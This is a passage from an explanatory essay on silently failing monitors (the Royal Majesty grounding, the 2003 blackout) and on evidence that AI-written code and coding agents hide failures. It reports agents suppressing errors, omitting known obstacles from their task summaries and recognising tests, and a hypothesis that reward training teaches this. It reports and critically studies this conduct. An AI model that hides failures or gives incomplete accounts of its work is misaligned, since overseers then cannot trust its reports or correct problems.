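Adding more people never brings the last column below 30%. The figures are invented, but a similar limit will exist whenever the shared source hides a problem.

A second person helps more by checking a different source than by reading the same one more carefully. If one person uses the dashboard and misses 40% of problems, and a colleague looks only at the warehouse's log and independently misses 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. Two people who are more careful but both use the dashboard miss 31%.

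AI-written summaries create the same dependence during an incident. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a discussion among practitioners who worry that responders will lose context because they join only after AI has done much of the initial investigation. If the summary names a database as the cause, everyone who joins the call starts with the database in mind. Five engineers may then agree on a cause that has been investigated only once. The same problem can occur before release if one model writes an error handler, its tests and the review comments.

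Checking the facts in a summary may not expose a wrong conclusion. In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study from a company that sells diagnostic software for AI agents, testers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the logs of a checkout service and traced them to the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier. An engineer who looked up the errors and the restart would have found both. To see that the conclusion was wrong, she would have had to check whether the service was failing at the time of the request. The company had an interest in showing an unaided agent fail, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

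### Engineers given a wrong AI diagnosis

No published experiment seems to have given on-call engineers a wrong AI diagnosis during an incident and measured what they did. The closest study from 2026 is a small one in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, which concerns faults in the kind of neural network behind language models. Twenty-one developers each read descriptions of four real bugs and chose a repair for each. For two of the four, they also saw a diagnosis from an automated tool. The tool had identified the right general category of fault for all four bugs but the wrong root cause for three.

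Across the three cases with a wrong root cause, the developers still chose the correct repair more often with the diagnosis (26 times out of 33) than without it (16 out of 30). A partly wrong diagnosis can evidently help if it points to the right part of the system. These cases are very different from a monitor that reports a broken link as healthy, or a summary that blames the wrong company. Less reassuringly, in the case where the diagnosis helped least, accuracy rose only from 56% to 67%, but average confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence, since there were only about ten people in each condition.

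*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers without AI solved more debugging tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions than programmers with it. Some of those with AI got stuck following wrong advice that could not lead to a fix. According to the paper, the results are too coarse to show that AI help makes debugging worse.

A much larger experiment did vary how misleading the AI was. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases with several kinds of AI help, according to TDAI, a data research institute at Ohio State University. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding notes that highlighted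 the relevant patient data made no significant difference. The participants could see the patients' vital signs, much as Skitka's students could see their gauges.

Engineers may be more careful than that, and some believe they are. *ARGUS* (2026) interviewed six engineers about an AI tool that diagnoses faults in server clusters, and found that engineers verify each command it suggests before running it. But the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also believed in checking first. And an engineer can verify that a restart command is correct and safe without asking whether the service needed restarting.

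*EAIR* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents whose design would also work well on people. Each agent reviews the same fictional 47-minute outage of a payment system. The true cause is an internal change that cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20, but a colleague's report blames an outside supplier. The logs are enough to refute the report, because the internal errors began about two minutes before the supplier's first error, though the agent sees them only on request. Each agent records a private opinion before and after investigating, then writes a public report. With engineers in place of the agents, these records would show whether someone who repeated the wrong diagnosis had never opened the logs, had read them and still believed the colleague, or had privately disagreed but repeated it anyway.

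## Two accidents with silently failed monitors: the Royal Majesty in 1995 and the 2003 blackout

Most of the laboratory sessions lasted no more than a few hours, and the participants knew that nothing real depended on them. In 1995, experienced professionals on a cruise ship relied for about 33 hours on monitors that had stopped working. In 2003, experienced professionals in the control room of an Ohio power company did the same for about an hour and a half. Neither system contained AI, but in both a monitoring component failed silently. Official investigators later reconstructed the accidents from logs, equipment tests, phone recordings and testimony.

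### How the ship lost its GPS

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable.

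The cable connecting the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver to its antenna lay unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where anyone walking past could kick it. Before departure the navigator tested the equipment and found it in perfect order. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with the position from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52 the cable's connection at the antenna separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The signal came back briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11.

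The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading. The estimate took no account of the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. Seventeen miles in 33 hours is an average drift of about half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel. (The NTSB gives the time as more than 34 hours, but its own clock times come to a little over 33.)

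The receiver signalled the change in four ways, and none of them reached an officer.

| Signal | Why it had no effect |
|---|---|
| One second of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console |
| The letters SOL and DR on the receiver's small screen | They were much smaller than the coordinates that officers went there to read |
| A marker in the data sent to the autopilot, changed from "valid" to "invalid" | The autopilot's software did not read the marker |
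| A switch that could set off an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm to it |

The unread marker came from a misunderstanding between two manufacturers. The industry's data standard had no code for a GPS receiver that was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the GPS label and marked the data invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position, so it did not program the autopilot to look for the marker. The autopilot steered by the dead-reckoned position as if it had come from satellites, and the display on the main console did not change.

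### An alarm that could not sound

The autopilot did have a safeguard against bad GPS data. It continuously made its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared this with the position from the receiver. Let *G* be the receiver's position, *A* the autopilot's estimate and *P* the ship's true position. The officers needed to know whether *G* was far from *P*, but the alarm sounded only if

|*G* − *A*| > 200 metres.

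This works while *G* comes from satellites, because a sudden error in *G* does not affect *A*. After 13:11, however, *G* and *A* were both dead-reckoning estimates based on the same compass and speed sensor. They stayed almost identical as they drifted away from *P*, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship went off course. Another alarm was meant to sound if the ship left its planned track, but it also used *G*, and the autopilot was steering to keep *G* on the track.

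The ship would probably have been safer with a receiver that had no fallback. When investigators removed both the satellite signal and the speed and heading data, the receiver kept sending its last position unchanged. STN Atlas said an unchanging position would have set off the 200-metre alarm. At 19 knots a ship covers 200 metres in about 20 seconds, so the crew would presumably have learned of the fault within about a minute.

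The officers had good reason to expect a loud alarm, because earlier signal interruptions, which they called "chopping", had usually set it off and had made the radar map jump about. They had probably come to rely on the alarm alone, although it was meant as a backup to the letters on the receiver, which were the primary sign of a lost signal. The NTSB uses a borrowed term, "primary/backup inversion", for this.

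### What the officers could have checked

The captain required the officer on watch to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. If the officers did this, they read the receiver's coordinates about 33 times after the signal failed, each time with SOL and DR on the same small screen. All of them testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. The officers had often seen the letters before, during chopping, and the NTSB suggests they may have learned to pay them little attention.

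Each hour, the officers copied the GPS position onto a paper chart. The radar map used the same GPS position, so the two agreed even when the GPS was wrong, and plotting only appeared to check the automation. Even an officer who thought about every number he wrote down, unlike Bainbridge's operators, would have gained little from plotting unless he also noticed the letters.

The Loran-C receiver could have exposed the GPS error. It showed the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to differ by up to a mile. If the drift was steady, the difference would have exceeded that about two hours after the failure and reached 12 miles within a day. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart.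 That is hard to believe, because the error must have been around 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

That evening the officers also had evidence from outside the ship:

- **18:45.** The chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away, that marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. He later told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but not that he had been unable to confirm it by eye.
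- **About 20:30.** Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer, who had taken over at 20:00, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- **20:42.** Two fishing boats began trying to reach the ship by radio, and one of them gave its true position. No one on the bridge answered them.
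- **21:45.** The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes, but he had not. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track.
- **Shortly after 22:10.** A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again did nothing, and the ship sailed through it.

The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond to the fishing boats, partly because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. It could not establish whether he was listening, but if he did hear the call, his mistake about his own position would have made a correct report seem to be about another ship.

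The master visited the bridge and telephoned it repeatedly, but everything he checked depended on the GPS. He looked at the map and the plotted positions, which both used the GPS position, and he asked about the buoys. The chief officer had relied on the GPS to identify the first buoy, and the second officer had relied on it instead of sighting the second. The depth sounder was independent of the GPS and could have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Its alarm should have been set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in harbour.

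### FirstEnergy's alarms stop at 14:14

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It started in northern Ohio, on power lines run by the utility FirstEnergy. Most of this account comes from the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up to investigate.

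FirstEnergy's operators monitored their grid through an energy management system, software that collects readings from equipment and raises alarms for events such as a line disconnecting. A grid produces far more readings than people can watch, so operators depend on alarms to know which readings need attention.

The last valid alarm came at 14:14. FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled while processing an event and never finished. New readings piled up behind it until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The program could have been set up to raise an alarm about its own failure, but FirstEnergy's lacked this feature, so the operators stopped getting alarms. The fault was in a system of about four million lines of C code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). FirstEnergy's staff had seen alarms fail before, but they did not recognise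 this kind of failure or know how to fix it.

Most of the system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have found the true state of the grid by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to, because they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing important had changed.

### What the IT staff knew

The software automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff several times. At about 14:20 some remote terminals stopped working. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over all its work, including the alarm program, which remained stalled. The backup failed at 14:54.

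The IT staff started work on the servers without telling the control room. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thinks the IT staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server. The diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had done what software engineers call a liveness check, which tests whether a program is running, not whether it works. They could have discovered the fault by asking an operator whether any alarms were arriving.

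The operators had some clues of their own. At 14:36 a technician phoned to say that the terminal at his site was dead. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts that recorded the state of the grid kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, much as the shop's dashboard kept showing "connected". The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

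### What callers told the control room

Meanwhile, three major power lines failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The third line, which ran between FirstEnergy and a neighbouring utility, AEP, had also disconnected briefly at 14:27. The operators received no alarm for any of these events, but people kept phoning them. Two of the callers in the table, MISO and PJM, were regional organisations that oversaw the reliability of the grid.

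| Time | Caller | Report | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | The shared line disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | They had seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP | Its equipment confirmed the event | They had no alarms, so they saw no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and signs of a disturbance | The trouble was probably somebody else's |
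| 15:36 | MISO | One line would overload if a second failed (it had failed four minutes earlier) | No sign that they grasped the danger |
| 15:45 | AEP | More lines were overloaded | They realised that the shared line was out |
| 15:56 | PJM | Another major line seemed to be overloaded | They thought AEP must have lost something important |

At 15:42, between these calls, an operator told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". (According to another passage of the task force's report, it was the IT staff who told the operators about the alarms.) By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was warning his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected, and within minutes the failures spread far beyond Ohio.

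The response at 15:19 is the clearest error of reasoning. AEP was reporting an event that should have set off an alarm at FirstEnergy, and the operators treated the absence of an alarm as evidence that AEP was mistaken. The alarm would also have been absent if FirstEnergy's alarms were not working, so its absence could not show which explanation was right. The operators had reason to consider an alarm failure, since one FirstEnergy employee told investigators that, in his experience as an operator, such failures were not unusual.

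However, the call was easier to dismiss at the time than it seems now. The shared line had reconnected, so its status on the screen would probably have looked normal. AEP also had doubts, and a minute later it decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke". But an operator who had checked the rest of the grid could have found that another line had been out since 15:05.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected. With alarms, the operators would have had an hour after the first line failed to decide to do this. But they had no simulator training or formal preparation for emergencies. AEP and PJM saw a dangerous overload at about 15:35 and did not find a practical remedy in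 time.

### A plausible fallback and a dead alarm

After the ship's GPS receiver failed, it continued to supply positions, which were nearly right at first. An officer who compared GPS with Loran-C at 13:15 on the first day would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted the GPS more as a result. Repeating the comparison would have been much more likely to reveal the error as it grew. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped producing any alarms once it stalled, so one deliberate test at any time after 14:14 would have exposed the failure.

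People can also notice that an alarm has failed by its silence, if it normally sounds often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working system would have raised four alarms an hour on a busy afternoon, at random times. The chance of hearing none for *t* hours is then e^(−4*t*), which is about 30% for the 18 minutes before AEP's first call and only about 1% for the 65 minutes before its second, at 15:19. By then the silence would have been strong evidence that the alarms were broken. If the alarm normally sounded once a week, an hour of silence would be almost no evidence of a failure. Most monitors in a well-run software system are closer to the second case, because their teams try to keep alerts rare.

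The ship's officers had no such clue, since the position on their console updated as usual. They also had a detailed map that showed the ship exactly where it should have been, which was more persuasive than silence. The NTSB concluded that they were in effect "sailing the map display". FirstEnergy's operators dismissed the calls even without a false picture of this kind. Unlike the participants in Wickens and colleagues' experiment, they could not see that anything was missing, so the silence had the same effect as a wrong diagnosis that all was well.

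The blackout also involved stale information that looked current. A MISO monitoring tool still counted the line lost at 15:05 as available, so it failed to predict the next overload. The flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts were another case. When one component stops, others may continue to display its last output, which can look like a plausible current reading.

### Complacency or poor design?

Complacency fairly describes the ship's officers' failure to use the Loran-C. It was an independent source in the chart room, where they went to plot the position anyway, and reading it would have taken a minute or two. Ordinary seamanship required them to use more than one source. Researchers who dispute the concept object to inferring complacency from the accident alone, but here the second officer himself testified that he did not check the Loran-C.

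His conduct after 20:30 was automation bias. By then the lookouts were bringing him evidence without his having to look for it, but he trusted the GPS position over it. His false report to the master was a different kind of failure, a breach of the master's orders, although confidence in the GPS may have made it seem harmless.

The bridge's design gave the officers little chance of noticing the failure when it happened. Anyone at the main console at 13:11 would have seen no change, and probably would not have heard one second of quiet chirping from the chart room. The company required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how, and it had not bought them any formal training on the system. The NTSB named the company's training, the equipment's design and its operating procedures as probable causes, along with the officers' overreliance and the second officer's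 failure to act.

STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next step. The 200-metre alarm already automated some of that supervision, and the officers stopped reading the receiver partly because they trusted the alarm.

Complacency explains much less of what happened at FirstEnergy. Between 14:14 and 14:32, the operators did not skip any required checks. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working, or to test the tools properly after a repair. The control room also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many other control rooms had, and such a map might have shown the lost lines.

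Automation bias explains part of what happened after AEP's first call, because operators trusted the absence of alarms over reports from people with working instruments. But the clues did not all reach the same person. The operators kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them, and some worked across a hall from the others. The pattern investigators see when they compare all the transcripts may not have been visible to any one operator.

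NERC was the industry body that set reliability standards for the grid. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argues that the causes were decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, not "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. This is plainly right about the trees, which someone should have cut. With the alarms, FirstEnergy was better placed to act than its operators. It had used the system since 1995, so it had eight years to arrange for a warning if the alarm program stopped, while the operators had less than two hours, in the middle of other work, to realise that their alarms had failed.

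## Does AI-written error handling hide more failures? Audits of public code

People wrote the software that failed on the Royal Majesty and at FirstEnergy, and they were writing poor error handling long before AI systems could write code. Their record is a useful baseline for judging whether AI does worse.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures randomly sampled from user reports rated major or worse, in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software had detected an error it could have survived and then handled it wrongly.

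Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster of machines after catching too broad a class of errors, or was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" still in it. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

Yuan and colleagues started from disasters and worked back to their causes, so the 92% figure does not show how often bad handlers lead to disasters. Their sample also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed. Only one of the 48 failures involved wrong results, and nearly all the rest were data losses, crashes or hangs. The study shows that people write bad error handling even in mature, heavily tested systems, but it does not measure how often silent failures occur.

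An error handler that shuts down a whole cluster over a minor error does "fail obviously", as Bainbridge wanted, but it causes far more harm than the original error. A good handler makes the failure visible and stops only what cannot safely continue.

### A scanner for false success

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) set out to measure whether AI-written code hides failures more often than human-written code does. A program has what Parris calls "failure truthfulness" if its outputs accurately show whether it succeeded or failed internally. The function below, adapted from an illustration in the paper, lacks this property.

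```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.write(order)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("write failed")
        return {"status": "ok"}    # same answer as a success
```

If the database is down, the customer gets a confirmation but the order is lost. The handler logs the error, so an engineer who checked the log would find it. But the code that called `save_order` gets "ok" either way, so it cannot react to the failure, and nobody gets a page unless someone has written an alert rule for that log line. Changing the last line to `raise` would keep the log entry and pass the error to the caller.

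AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) is a scanner that reads code without running it and looks for patterns like this one. It has 15 checks, 13 automatic and two that need a human reviewer. Parris ran it on 955 files from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, and on 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar sizes.

| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
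| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript only | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript only | 0.319 | 0.224 |

Under the scanner's rules, a high-severity finding is a pattern that clearly conceals a failure. The AI files had 80% more high-severity findings overall, and more in each language. The gap was much smaller (716 against 617) for medium-severity findings, which cover risky ambiguities.

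### Where the AI files did no worse

Parris also gives counts for six of the individual checks, and they are much more mixed than the overall figure.

| Check | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Code suppresses exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Code relaxes safeguards in test environments | 23 | 13 |
| Fallbacks weaken guarantees | 33 | 35 |
| Code presents degraded output as reliable | 43 | 45 |
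| An empty result could mean "nothing found" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks run unsupervised | 80 | 96 |

The AI files did clearly worse on exceptions, about the same on fallbacks, and slightly better on background tasks. Background tasks matter here because a connection monitor is one: it runs in a loop beside the main program, which may keep running if the monitor stops. The difference of 16 on background tasks could easily be chance, although an earlier pilot by Parris, with 300 files in each group, found a difference in the same direction (15 against 28).

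A monitor can therefore fail in two ways, which the audit counts separately. It can stop without anyone noticing, or it can keep running but discard errors, as the shop's monitor did. In the audit, AI-written code looks worse only for the second kind of failure.

The AI files had 184 more high-severity findings, and differences in exceptions and test environments account for 88 of them. Parris does not show where the other 96 came from.

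A few files can heavily affect results like these. In the pilot, human TypeScript files had 32 high-severity findings per hundred files, against 15 for AI files. But 22 of the 32 came from a single file, and without it the human rate fell below the AI rate. For Python, the human and AI rates were about the same in the pilot, but the larger comparison found a bigger ratio for Python than for the other two languages. The overall ratio in the larger comparison was 1.8, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 2.1 if every finding were independent. The true margin is wider because findings cluster in files and projects.

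The clustering is probably worse among the AI files. Parris took the human files from 279 repositories, with at most four from each. The AI files came from only 135, an average of seven each, so a few carelessly written repositories could raise the AI figure more easily than the human one.

### What a finding is worth

A finding is a match with a pattern, and Parris warns that not every match is a defect. Some programs should ignore some errors. For example, an online shop should still show the price of a jumper if its picture fails to load.

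Yuan and colleagues' work gives some idea of how a checker's findings relate to real faults. They built a checker called Aspirator from simple patterns in the catastrophic failures they had studied, and ran it on nine established systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. By the time of publication, developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of those 500 findings. Some of the others may have been real faults that developers had not yet dealt with. Parris does not report a similar check of AIRA's findings by the code's maintainers. Even a high rate of false alarms would not change the ratio between AI and human files if the rate were the same for both, but nobody has tested whether it is.

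Counting bad handlers per file also doesn't show whether AI writes worse handlers or just more of them. Suppose that human files contain two handlers each and AI files three, and that one handler in ten is bad in both. The AI files would then have 50% more bad handlers, even though AI's handlers were no worse on average. Operators should worry in either case, because the system can hide more failures. But the remedies differ. If the problem is the number of handlers, a team could tell its agents to catch errors only when there is a specific reason to.

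Parris matched files by language and size but not by purpose, and a payment service needs stricter error handling than a web page. The scanner cannot identify who wrote each line, so a person may have written a handler in an "AI" file, and some "human" files may contain undeclared AI help. Such mixing would make the true difference larger than the measured one. A single author noticed the pattern, proposed the explanation, derived the checks from it and ran the comparison. The scanner is open source, so other researchers could repeat the work.

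Parris also had a language model apply the checks to three files from the systems where Parris had first noticed the pattern. The scanner had reported 22 failed checks across these files, and the model passed 17 of the 22. Parris concludes that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. The result would be the same if the model was right and the scanner had raised 17 false alarms. Nobody reviewed the 17 disagreements to find out, though it would have taken little work.

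### Does training teach models to hide failures?

Parris has an explanation for the pattern, called the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Developers train models partly by scoring their output and reinforcing what scores well. A program that crashes gets a bad score, while one that finishes with a degraded or wrong result often gets a better one, so models learn to write code that keeps going. The argument has three premises:

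1. Training scores a visible failure lower than a hidden one.
2. Models learn from those scores to hide failures in the code they write.
3. That lesson is what produces the extra findings in AI files.

Parris offers no measurements to show that training scores hidden failures higher. The premise is plausible for casual rating and shallow tests, but false for tests that cover failure. If a program has to read a file of orders and the file is missing, it could raise an error and stop, or it could catch the error and return an empty list. A human rater who only watches whether the program finishes will prefer the second version. An automated test that checks for the right orders will fail both. A test that removes the file on purpose and expects an error will pass only the first.

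There is evidence that ordinary tests let faulty code through. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the small, older model GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available tests but still contained a security flaw. One agent had to fix a program that built a system command from a user's text, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless text, and training that relied on those tests would have rewarded it. These were security flaws rather than swallowed exceptions, but a test that never causes a failure will miss both.

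The second premise is that models learn the habit from their scores. Agents do show the habit, whatever its source. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools in 2025 and recorded hundreds of failures. It found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user about them. In a journal app, the button for an AI summary failed on the server. The agent's code caught the error and logged it to the browser's developer console, which hardly any users open, while the screen kept showing "Generating…". DAPLab had no human-written apps for comparison.

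But models also learn from human code, which includes handlers like those that Yuan and colleagues found. Imitation could explain why AI-written code swallows exceptions, but it explains less well why it does so more often than human code, unless models learn mainly from tutorials and short examples, which contain little error handling. Agents' instructions might matter too, since an agent asked to stop a program from crashing can do so with an empty handler.

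The third premise, that rewards account for the extra findings, fits only part of the data. Parris chose all 15 checks because the hypothesis predicted those patterns. If models had learned a general habit of hiding failure, the AI files should also have had more undisclosed fallbacks and more degraded output presented as reliable, but they had about as many as the human files. Parris accepts that the results do not support the strongest version of the hypothesis, and argues for a narrower one centred on exception handling. That may be correct, but the narrower version was based on these results, so testing it requires new data.

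The most useful test, which Parris lists as a next step, would compare the same model before and after training with rewards. Researchers could give both versions the same unfinished functions to complete, such as one that saves an order or watches a connection. Unfinished code suits this test better than written requests because a model that has only learned to predict text is poor at following instructions. The researchers would then run each completed function with the database or network deliberately broken and count how often the function reported the failure to the calling program. Equal rates of hidden failures would rule out rewards as the cause, while a higher rate in the trained version would be the first direct support for the hypothesis.

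Some developers of open-weight models publish both an early and a finished version, so outsiders could try a rough form of this now. It would be rough because the finished version has usually also been trained on examples that people wrote or selected, which could change its error handling even without rewards. A laboratory with access to the versions in between could separate the effect of those examples from the effect of rewards.

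If models write code that hides failures because of how developers score the models, developers could add tests that deliberately cause failures, and reward code that reports them. If the pattern comes from human examples, cleaner training data would help more.

### What agents write in logs

Even a correct error handler helps an operator only if it leaves a record she can find. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same open-source projects. They counted changes to logging statements, the lines of code that write messages to a program's log.

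In 45 of 77 projects (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, and in 29 they changed it in a larger share. In the typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often. The size of the changes may explain some of this modest difference, because agents mostly made smaller ones, which offer fewer occasions to edit logging. Among large changes that touched logging, agents and people wrote logging statements at almost the same rate.

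Agents and people mostly put log messages in similar places, including error handlers, so the study provides no evidence that agents leave handlers without logs more often than people do. But people put more logging inside loops than agents did in about a third of the projects, and wrote more messages at the "info" level, which records normal events, in about a quarter. These routine messages could matter more than error messages in a connection monitor. If the monitor logs "reply received" after every successful ping, those messages stop when the link drops, so an engineer can see when the last reply came even if the handler catches the error without logging it.

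Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to follow logging requests 67% of the time. That figure appears to rest on just 15 pull requests whose task descriptions included such a request.

| Where the request appeared | Request | Pull requests | Agent complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Add logs | 5 | 2 |
| Task description | Change logs | 8 | 3 |
| Task description | Remove logs | 2 | 0 |
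| Standing instructions for agents | Add logs | 36 | 3 |
| Standing instructions for agents | Remove logs | 10 | 10 |

With ten failures in 15 cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Detailed requests did no better than vague ones, but 11 of one and four of the other are too few for a reliable comparison. The standing instructions are files that a project keeps for every agent to read. Agents appeared to do much worse with these, adding logs in only three of 36 cases. However, some agents may never have seen the file, and a general rule to log errors doesn't require a new log line in every change. The perfect score for removing logs comes from a single project that told agents to delete their temporary debugging messages, and agents that never wrote any would also have counted as complying.

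The study therefore supports only the conclusion that writing "log all errors" in an instructions file does not ensure that an agent will do it. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block a change with missing logs, which is sensible even if the failure rate is well below 67%.

They also describe people as "silent janitors" who clean up after agents, because people made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in agents' pull requests. This is less striking when compared with human pull requests, where people made 99.5% of the later changes. Agents and other bots had therefore taken over some of the cleanup. Authors or colleagues also revised logging more often in human pull requests than in agents' (81.6% against 77.2%).

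Agents' logging may have been revised less because it was better to begin with or because people looked at it less closely, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Review comments about logging were equally rare for agents and humans, at about 2% of pull requests. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers notice a bad handler when they do look.

Both this study and the AIRA audit took their AI-written code from AIDev, so they are less independent than they seem. The agents in AIDev also use old models. Ouatiti and colleagues give GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples, and developers have since replaced both several times. Newer models are far better programmers, but they could have improved at finishing tasks without improving at writing error handlers that report failures accurately.

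### What agents report about their own work

The most recent evidence concerns another kind of report, the summary a coding agent usually writes when it finishes a task. Many users read this summary instead of the code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

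In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for the models, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats OpenAI's summary that the obstacles were "known", which means the models had not overlooked them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model is more candid when it suspects a test, it will leave out more in ordinary use than the results suggest.

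These tests did not measure how the models write error handlers, but an omission in an agent's summary can lead to a swallowed exception. In another of DAPLab's examples, an agent building a journal app did not have the key that the app needed to use an outside AI service. It put in a placeholder and did not ask for a real key. Every request to the service then failed, and the app fell back to showing the user a stock summary that began "Today was a good day". The agent could have prevented this by reporting the missing key.

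OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. That is more encouraging than the results on logging requests, though the models are much newer and the instructions come from the company that makes the tool. A team that uses the models through another tool may not get those instructions, but it could write its own. It could then give the agent a task with a necessary file missing and check whether the agent reports the missing file in its summary.

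## An outage caused by one changed word in an error handler

The audits count suspicious error handlers in public code but don't track what happens when that code runs. On 15 July 2025, the website sketch.dev had outages because an AI had changed an error handler, and the company that runs the site published an account of the failure. The company makes a coding agent, which the project page for boldsoftware's *Sketch* describes as running in a terminal and putting its work on a separate branch for people to review. An AI was refactoring the company's code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. While moving a block from one file to another, the AI replaced `break` with `continue`.

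### What the two words do

`break` and `continue` both control loops, the parts of a program that repeat. `break` ends the loop, and the program moves on to the code after it. `continue` skips the rest of the current round and starts the next one.

The company left out most of the loop when it published the handler. The loop was probably similar to the one in the documentation for go-github, a library for getting data from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub sends long lists one page at a time, so the program requests and stores each page until none are left. Here is a simplified version in Python, with the original handler.

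```python
def list_projects(user):
    projects = []
    page = 1
    while True:
        try:
            batch, next_page = fetch(user, page)
        except APIError as err:
            log.warning("could not fetch projects: %s", err)
            break                   # after the move: continue
        projects.extend(batch)
        if next_page == 0:
            break
        page = next_page
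    return projects
```

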